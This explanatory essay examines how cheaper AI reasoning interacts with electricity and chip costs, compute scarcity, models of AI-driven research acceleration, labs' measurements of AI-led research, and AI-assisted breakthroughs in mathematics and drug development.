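Electricity sets a lower limit on what computation costs. *Photons = Tokens* gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token, depending on the size of the model. A million output tokens would take 0.1 to 2 kilowatt-hours, or 1 to 20 cents of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The prices of the cheapest models are already close to this floor, the cost of electricity. If GPT-5.6 Luna writes a thousand tokens per science question, the electricity costs between 0.001 and 0.02 cents of the 0.04-cent price. Even at the lower figure, prices that kept falling 13-fold a year would reach the cost of the electricity in under a year and a half, unless the energy needed per token also fell.

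Altman has forecast that the cost of intelligence will eventually approach the cost of electricity. For now, the chips cost far more than the power that runs them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives their price as tens of thousands of dollars each. Suppose a chip, with its share of the server and building, costs $40,000, lasts five years and draws 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. Depreciation is then $8,000 a year, and electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $1,300, or 14% of the combined cost.

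OpenAI's revenue is also far higher than the cost of power. At the end of 2025 it was taking in about $10.5 billion a year per gigawatt of computing capacity, according to Friar's published figures. Supplying a gigawatt of power continuously for a year, at the same electricity price, costs about $880 million, a twelfth as much. For the price of AI to approach the cost of power, chips would have to become much cheaper or last much longer, and companies would have to spread their research costs and profits over far more use.

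Electricity also limits how far the cost of the billion-dollar workload can fall. If electricity makes up 14% of that cost, the power bill starts at $140 million. Better methods lower the bill because they need fewer operations. If they improve threefold a year, the bill would be about $190,000 after six years, which is most of the $244,000 that the whole workload should cost by then at the fourfold annual rate of decline. That rate could not last much longer unless chips also used less energy per operation. The floor set by electricity falls as long as energy use per task does, though the data centres' own demand may push up the price of power.

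Chips lose value even while they still work. If compute per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, a buyer five years from now could get the computing power of a chip that costs $40,000 today for about $5,300. The owner therefore has to earn back most of the purchase price early, unless demand grows so fast that old chips stay valuable.

A glut could bring prices down to the cost of electricity much sooner. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* explains that a factory owner who has already paid for the machines will keep them running as long as each sale brings in more than the extra cost of making the product. The owner of idle chips would likewise accept any price above the cost of power. Customers would benefit for a while, but investors who weren't getting their money back would stop paying for new chips.

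### What companies have built and how they pay for it

There is no sign of such a glut yet. Epoch AI says demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, although supply is growing fast. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that the capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. They also report that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

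Epoch AI also estimates that total capacity, counted in simple arithmetic operations, grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Besides doing arithmetic, the chips running a model have to fetch its parameters from memory and pass results to one another, so better memory and connections can increase output even when the number of operations per second stays the same.

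When computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, over 60% of it at the end of a year is less than a year old. Companies therefore have little experience of how long today's chips last under constant use, and replacements for worn-out chips are still a small share of their purchases. If the stock stopped growing and each chip lasted five years, companies would have to replace a fifth of it every year.

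Manufacturers can raise output quickly. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before. The chips were also more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled, to the equivalent of about 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. But different designs compete for the same factories. Stratechery observes that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is short of capacity, so when Anthropic secured a large supply of TPUs, fewer were left for Google.

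The leading developers' spending has grown faster than total computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, a yearly rate of almost $40 billion. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Since capacity is growing more slowly, the two companies must be taking a larger share of it, paying more for it, or both. Three more years of fourfold growth would bring Anthropic's spending to about $2.6 trillion a year, more than the annual output of all but the largest national economies.

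By Friar's figures, OpenAI's revenue also rose about 3.2-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, roughly as fast as its spending on compute. But if revenue and costs grow at the same rate, so does any loss. A company with $10 billion of revenue and $15 billion of costs loses $5 billion, and if both triple, it loses $15 billion. Its investors have to cover the growing losses until revenue grows faster than costs or the company expands more slowly.

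Genewein and colleagues think that effective compute might keep growing without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, a thousandfold increase. Recent construction is consistent with an increase of roughly that size, but not with every part of their arithmetic. They assume that chips and investment together increase capacity 3.75-fold a year, whereas total capacity grew 2.6-fold. Combined with threefold better methods, 2.6-fold growth gives 7.8-fold a year, or about 475-fold in three years. With Epoch AI's figure for running agents, the total would be about 2,600-fold.

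The largest training runs face a tighter limit. If the computation they use keeps growing fourfold a year while total capacity grows 2.6-fold, their share of the total doubles about every 19 months. Developers can train for longer or shift chips from serving customers to training, but eventually training runs can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

### Why cheap reasoning has an opportunity cost

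While chips are scarce, the opportunity cost of using one, which is the value of its best alternative use, may matter more than the cost of running it. A company that uses a chip to answer one customer can't use it at the same time to train a new model or serve someone else.

The chip in the earlier example costs about $1.06 an hour to own and run, including 15 cents for electricity. Suppose one customer pays $2 an hour for routine answers and another pays $5 for a coding agent. A company with spare chips earns a profit by serving both. If every chip is busy, the company gives up $5 in revenue for each hour it spends on routine answers, so it may raise their price, limit how much the first customer can use, or stop offering the service. A training run that the company expects to be worth $8 an hour would displace both customers.

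According to Stratechery, the growth of Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business, disappointed investors because Microsoft gave new chips to its own products and researchers first and Azure got what was left. Amy Hood, the finance chief, said Azure would have grown by over 40% if it had received all the chips that came into service in two recent quarters. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, defended the decision by saying that Microsoft's own products had higher margins and brought in more over a customer's lifetime.

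When Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, it limited access because the model could find and exploit security flaws. Stratechery suggests that a shortage of compute was another reason, since Anthropic was already struggling to serve its existing customers. When OpenAI uses a chip to run ChatGPT for non-paying users, it can't use that chip to serve businesses that would pay for agents. Meta gives up less when it serves consumers, because it has no cloud business competing for its chips. Anyone who runs an open-weight model avoids the developer's mark-up but still needs chips that other people want too.

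When every chip is busy, the lowest price at which a company will do a task is roughly

chip time the task needs × value of that time in its best alternative use

Better methods reduce the chip time a workload needs, but they can also make each hour of chip time more valuable, because the same chip can do more profitable work. If the time needed falls fourfold in a year while the value of an hour doubles, the price of the workload only halves. At that rate, the billion-dollar workload would cost about $16 million after six years, instead of the $244,000 it would cost if the value of an hour stayed the same.

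## When the computation is spent on AI research

AI research is one of the uses competing for chips. A developer can run copies of its best model to write code, plan experiments and look for better training methods. Each improvement they find lets the same chips train a more capable model or run more copies of the current one, and those copies can look for the next improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible result, called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company says it has not reached that point and that the outcome isn't inevitable.

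In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of machine learning, asked how fast this would happen. He assumed that society spent a fixed sum each year on machines as able as computer scientists, and that more such machines would make computing improve faster. His equations reached infinity within a finite time, which he took as a sign that they would stop being valid before then.

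The loop can also slow down, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Removing duplicate documents from the training data, or correcting the balance between model size and the amount of text, works only once. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, none of it overlaps, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If r is 1, every later doubling also takes 12 months. If r is 2, the next takes about 8.5 months and the one after that 6, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months from the start. If r is 0.5, the next takes 24 months and the one after that 48.

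Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took this approach in a 2025 report for Forethought. They assumed that AI had fully automated AI research, which leaves r as the main unknown, and gave it a range of 1 to 4. Other published central estimates run from 0.83, based on computer chess, to 1.89, based on language models.

### Two conditions before full automation

People still do much of the research, and they may go on doing some of it for a long time. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research group, models this situation in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He objects that the usual calculation treats research as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could together outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks and tracks AI's capability and efficiency.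 He defines capability as the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as the amount of research that a unit of inference compute produces on the tasks AI can already do. He holds the number of chips and the number of human researchers fixed.

In this model, research capacity can never exceed either of two limits:

L + X  and  L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers, X is the work of the AI systems measured in researchers, and α is the share of tasks AI can do. The last term, σ, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. If σ is 0, extra work can't make up for any of the shortfall, and the second limit becomes the bottleneck formula for the case where AI does its share instantly. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61, which makes the limit much higher.

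With that value and 1,000 human researchers, his full formula gives these research capacities, again measured in researchers:

| AI labour (researcher-equivalents) | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,300 | 11,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,800 | 207,000 |

Research capacity becomes very large only when the amount of AI labour and the share of tasks AI can do both increase. If AI can do only half the tasks, raising its labour from the equivalent of 10,000 researchers to a million adds little, because the 1,000 people still have to do the other half. With only 1,000 researchers' worth of AI labour, raising the share of tasks it can do from 50% to 90% leaves capacity at 2,000 researchers, because the same labour is spread over more tasks.

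Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires returns above one on both. Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency by dividing its growth rate by that of research staff. Efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year and staff numbers at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold, and the ratio of the logarithms of these rates is 1.07. Doubling research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain required.

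Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of the research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli estimates it from the growth of METR's time horizons since 2023. His calculation holds compute fixed, so he counts only the 46% of that growth that he credits to better methods. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Together these figures imply that doubling research raises the second limit about 11-fold, a return of 3.45.

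Both estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges:

| Returns above one | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both (self-sustaining acceleration) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the simulations only reflect the spread of weak historical data. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, as it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. A return just above the threshold wouldn't produce a sudden explosion. At 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research eventually speeds up progress by only about 5%. At 2.52, each doubling would make progress almost three times as fast, and at 0.45, about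 a third slower.

Better data on efficiency growth would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on everything else combined. Acceleration became self-sustaining in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli pooled four estimates of the yearly efficiency gain. Three are between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold, but the fourth, from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues with old and new model designs, is only about 9% because it includes only improvements that work equally well at any scale. This low estimate deserves more attention than it gets as part of an average, because if the number of chips stayed fixed, training runs would stop growing and developers could no longer count on gains that appear only with larger runs. At 9% a year, the return on efficiency would be about 0.1, and the feedback loop would fade quickly.

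The capability estimate has a different weakness, because it measures a task's difficulty by its length. Choosing which idea to pursue may take an experienced researcher an hour and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. An AI system with much better judgment than any person could also speed up research enormously, but the model handles this poorly because it counts better work on an automated task only as more work. The model also cannot describe a world in which AI does all the research, because it always leaves some tasks to people. Eth and Davidson's calculation applies to that later stage, while Tadepalli's is about whether research would already be accelerating by itself before then.

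### Experiments need chips too

Both calculations leave out the limited supply of computation for experiments, which could stop the loop. Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing a training method usually means training a model. If a company's chips allow ten large experiments a month, a hundred times as many AI researchers can choose those experiments more carefully, but they can't run more than ten.

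How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how much buyers switch from one input to another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs can largely replace each other. If it is below 1, a shortage of either holds back the work. At 0, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

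Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity in 2025 from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute, and got two very different answers:

| What researchers need | Estimated elasticity | Standard error, including doubts about the data | Implication |
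|---|---|---|---|
| A quantity of compute | 2.58 | 0.68 | Researchers can replace compute |
| A number of experiments near the size of the best models | −0.10 | 0.30 | Researchers can hardly replace experiments |

Both rows use the same spending data. Over the decade, each operation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more compute per researcher. That looks like a switch from people to compute, so the first estimate is high. But the best models also grew much larger, so an experiment at their scale became more expensive. If researchers need experiments that large, companies kept paying for them as the price rose instead of switching to more staff. The second estimate is negative, which a true elasticity can't be, but it is well within the margin of error of zero.

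Whitfill and Wu lean cautiously towards the second answer. They had figures for only four companies, and estimated research compute at all four from a single reported ratio for OpenAI in 2024. The right answer also depends on the kind of research. A bug in the training software may show up in a tiny run, but the full advantage of transformers over LSTMs appeared only at large scale. Someone improving many small parts of a system can therefore get further without large experiments than someone looking for a successor to the transformer.

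More efficient training methods can also offer a way around the bottleneck. A method that makes training twice as efficient can reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works only if the company doesn't use the saving to train ever larger models, which need larger experiments to match. With a fixed stock of chips, it might well choose to keep its experiments small.

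OpenAI's experience suggests that chips are scarce in its research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026 because of security concerns. In the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59.2%. Work on other models absorbed about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. Restricting one model to slow AI research may therefore only move the compute to another.

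### What developers measure

The companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the measured work, but did none of it entirely by itself.

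According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic produced the estimate by drawing about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents and sorting them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, so an Anthropic model was judging the work of Anthropic's models. Tadepalli looked for data on capability and found that the company had published neither the task list nor the individual ratings, so outsiders can't repeat the exercise.

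According to OpenAI's activity data, by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025. Staff also posted fewer questions in a main channel for technical help, apparently because agents were answering them.

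But three days of an agent's time aren't necessarily worth three days of a researcher's. Agents may repeat one another's work or spend hours on a dead end. OpenAI's computing capacity also grew during the period, which could explain some of the extra experiments. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate, and possibly compute, to become the main bottlenecks, and doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with its activity figures.

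Finding out whether progress has sped up requires measuring the resulting models. METR did this at Anthropic over about 11 weeks, with access to internal data and interviews with roughly 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

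The size of the speed-up is much less certain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The main published measure is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so "twice as fast" depends on that index having evenly spaced units. Progress on messier work may also have been slower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

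If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast.
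3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed after several months is perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure, about twelvefold. But the second step assumes an elasticity of 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, and other assumptions give very different answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would need to work only about five times as fast to double progress, while Anthropic had suggested around 40 times.

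Anthropic's figure of 26% for the share of work Claude leads is hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up unless Claude also helps a great deal with the rest. If Claude did that 26% instantly and contributed nothing else, work would go only 1.35 times as fast under the bottleneck formula. Tadepalli's more generous formula allows a speed-up of at most 2.2 times, and it requires AI to do at least 59% of the tasks for a tenfold gain. Claude's help with the rest of the work may make up the difference, but employees may also overestimate how much faster they have become.

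### Slower loops through chips and the economy

A company can use better methods on every chip it owns as soon as it installs new software. AI can also increase the supply of computation by helping engineers design better chips, but this takes longer, because a manufacturer has to make and test each new design. Once a better chip is in production, it can soon provide a large share of computing capacity, because most of the capacity in use is less than a year old.

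AI could also help to produce more chips of any design, by running factories better and eventually by controlling robots that build them. This loop is slower still, because a new chip factory takes years to build and needs specialised machines, whose makers must also expand. AI could shorten the planning and find faults sooner, but builders would still have to wait for concrete to set and equipment to arrive.

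These loops can strengthen the one that runs through software. The amount of AI research depends on efficiency multiplied by the number and quality of chips, so the returns from better software and from more computing capacity add up. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of the total research done so far brings 0.8 doublings of efficiency. By itself, that loop slows down. If the same research also brings 0.3 doublings of computing capacity, the combined return is 1.1, and progress can accelerate. Delays in building chips would still limit the speed, even if progress could accelerate in the long run.

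In the widest loop, AI raises economic output, and investors spend part of the extra income on more chips. Investment in chips has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, mainly because companies moved money into AI from other uses, which they can't do indefinitely. Once AI's share of investment stops rising, spending on chips can grow only as fast as the economy. Even if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year, far above anything a rich country has sustained, spending on chips would take more than seven years to double.

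## What cheap reasoning does to scientific discovery

AI research is only a small part of science, but the argument for faster progress in the rest also starts from the idea that discoveries take effort and computation can supply it. Human researchers are making fewer discoveries for the same effort. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the decline in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). To keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so each unit of effort produced about a fortieth as much growth as it had in the 1930s.

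Economists describe this with an equation for the production of ideas:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, measured by how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. S is research effort, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at any one time. Doubling the effort doubles the pace if λ is 1, but raises it only 1.4-fold if λ is 0.5, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder discoveries become as technology advances. Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3.1 for the American economy, taking λ to be 1. At that value, once technology has doubled, each further percentage gain takes 8.6 times as much effort as it did before.

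In the long run, technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, so effort that grows 4% a year improves technology by about 1.3% a year. This ratio, the return to research r, is only about 0.3 for the whole economy, well below most estimates for AI software. General science is therefore unlikely to keep accelerating just because each discovery helps with the next, and would need research effort to grow much faster.

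MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI can provide much more research effort. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast. This difference has little effect while AI does a tiny share of research, but that could change quickly. If AI labour grew tenfold a year, in line with Genewein and colleagues' estimate for effective compute, it would go from 1% of the human total to 100 times that total in four years. Human research effort growing at 4% a year would take 117 years to increase a hundredfold.

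MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The equation gives a rough estimate of the research this would take. If λ is 1, progress depends only on the total effort so far, whenever it happens. A century of effort growing 4% a year adds up to about 1,260 years at today's level, so fitting it into ten years would take an average of 126 times today's effort. If λ is 0.5, the same progress would take about 970 times today's effort, because so many researchers working at once would duplicate far more of each other's work.

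But S includes more than thinking, because Bloom and colleagues calculated it from research spending, which also covers laboratories, instruments and trials. Cheap reasoning doesn't provide more of those. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect much larger gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology than in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

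### Where a computer can check the answer

In mathematics, a computer can do both the reasoning and the checking. The Riemann hypothesis is a good example. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that the inputs at which a certain function equals zero all lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers, apart from one well-understood set. The positions of these inputs determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

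AI approached the proof in stages. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems at once. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts, including one on a weaker form of the hypothesis. By November, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, AI had proved that all the zeros in question were within 3/8 of the line.

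Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the whole hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's own account, which is the main evidence of how much human guidance the proof took. His timeline runs from one of OpenAI's results of 6 October to 16 November, less than six weeks. He decided to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the matching situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, Claude proposed chaining together √X theta lifts, a type of transformation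 used in number theory, for a weighted sum over the primes up to X. Alpöge expects this step to astonish his colleagues. The argument derives from one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov devised for a related problem.

An expert chose the direction, and Claude did much of the hardest work that followed. Nobody has reported whether Claude could have found the direction alone, or whether a less expert user could have guided Claude to it.

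The amount of compute used to find the proof is also unknown. Grey Enlightenment (2026), in *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis...*, points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much of Anthropic's infrastructure he used. The compute needed to check the proof is public. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a mathematical argument. Although the proof is more than 17 million lines long, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker verified it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another in just over three minutes on 64. A day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof was correct and that it proved the right statement. Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics,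 already contained an expert-checked version of the hypothesis.

Whether the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time is a famous question with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that they can. According to company figures quoted in Willison's (2026) post about the announcement, the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started, and translating it into Lean and verifying it took another 17. If all of the roughly 10,000 agents in the group behind the final proof had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work.

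Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had spent almost a year on related work, also with much help from AI, before a breakthrough in mid-August. OpenAI started only after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. A company can use such a rumour to choose problems that its computation is likely to solve. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the drafts he and Alpöge had entered into its software. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. The 88 hours are therefore a poor guide to how long the agents would need on a problem that nobody else was close to solving.

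AI has also improved on the standard method for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is used in phones, medical scanners and radio equipment. Since 1965 the standard method has taken about n × log n steps for n data points. OpenAI's October release included a method that takes very slightly fewer. On 24 November OpenAI proved that about n × √(log n) steps are enough and that no method can do better within the standard model of such calculations, as Andreas Maier explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal* (2026). For a million data points, the new formula gives about 4.5 million steps instead of 20 million. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so the new method could still be slower on real hardware.

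Even a correct and very important proof may have little practical effect for a long time. Kovac reports in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that any uses of the Navier–Stokes result may be years away, if they come at all.

### From a hypothesis to an approved drug

A new drug has to pass tests that no computer can run. Steven Paul and colleagues, most of them at the drug company Eli Lilly, published typical times and success rates for each stage in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010):

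| Stage | Years | Share of projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that act on the chosen target | 1.0 | 80% |
| Selecting the most promising ones | 1.5 | 75% |
| Improving the molecule | 2.0 | 85% |
| Safety tests in the laboratory and in animals | 1.0 | 69% |
| Phase I: safety in a small number of people | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase II: first evidence that the drug works | 2.5 | 34% |
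| Phase III: large trials in patients | 2.5 | 70% |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 | 91% |
| Whole process | 13.5 | 4% |

AI can help most with the first three stages, which take 4.5 years, or a third of the total (p = 1/3 in the bottleneck formula). If AI makes these stages ten times faster, the whole process takes 9.45 years and goes 1.43 times as fast. If it makes them instantaneous, the other stages still take nine years, so the process goes only 1.5 times as fast. Even if every step except the human trials took no time, the process would still take 6.5 years, which is 2.1 times as fast as now. A tenfold speed-up in the first three stages is optimistic, since chemists still have to make and test the molecules.

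Rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, has followed this pattern. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that the drug acts on and to design the molecule. It had a candidate by early 2021, after about 18 months rather than the usual four and a half years. The first results from a Phase II trial came nearly four years later. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The results are promising, but the trial had only 71 patients in four groups, and the drug still needs larger trials and regulatory approval.

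Cheap reasoning might therefore help more by helping companies choose better drugs than by speeding up development. By Paul and colleagues' figures, only about 12% of drugs that enter human trials reach the market. The failure rate is highest in Phase II, often because the drug turns out not to work. If better predictions doubled the Phase II success rate to 68%, about 23% would reach the market. Each drug would take just as long, but companies would get twice as many from the same number of candidates, provided they could pay for twice as many Phase III trials.

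### A growing backlog of ideas

Some scientists report that they are already producing hypotheses faster than they can test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech (*AI in Science*, 2026). Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

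Saving seven hours a week is a modest gain compared with what the forecasts require. It means doing 40 hours of work in 33, or working about 1.2 times as fast. Scientists also spend some of the saved time checking the AI's output. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu's figure that 46% of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of it this way. The hours saved are the scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

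How scientists use AI helps to explain the backlog. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics with a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Both take a lot of time, but finishing them sooner doesn't shorten the time a cell culture needs to grow. Of those who answered the survey, 98% still expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though people who sign up for such a plan are likely to be optimistic about AI.

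A longer list of hypotheses can still be useful if AI also helps to choose among them. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year and 5% of them are right, which gives one discovery a year. If better selection raises the share to 10%, the laboratory makes two discoveries a year with the same staff and equipment. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes selection as beginning while AI is still generating hypotheses. Once most of the tested hypotheses are right, however, better selection can add few discoveries, and further gains require more tests.

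### What limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tried to work out how far intelligence can speed up progress in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrowed the economists' idea of marginal returns: how much more does an extra unit of intelligence achieve when everything else stays the same? He named five things that can hold it back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
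- **Lack of data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories, and more thinking can't replace measurements from a larger accelerator.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a far more intelligent forecaster could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits can all delay a useful discovery.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, however clever its designer.

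Amodei thought that intelligence would gradually find ways around many of these limits, but not around physical laws. He predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He was open to even more progress in that time, but very sceptical that a hundred years' worth could happen in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Sam Altman made a much bolder forecast of at least a century of progress in a single year.

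Even Amodei's tenfold acceleration would require big changes to clinical trials. Developing a drug, which now takes 13.5 years, would have to take 16 months, or companies would have to run many more projects at once and choose them much better. Amodei argues that trials are slow partly because most new drugs work only slightly better than the old ones. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. Covid-19 vaccines reached the public within a year because they were highly effective, the disease was common, and governments and companies ran several steps in parallel. But a six-month trial can't show that a drug slows dementia over five years, and rare side effects appear only after many people have taken a drug.

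Better simulation could replace some experiments. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence in minutes or hours, while laboratory methods can take months. But as Hall points out, researchers still have to make the protein and test it in a living system to confirm what it does. Simulating larger systems, such as a whole cell, takes much more data, and much of that data has to come from the experiments the simulation would replace.

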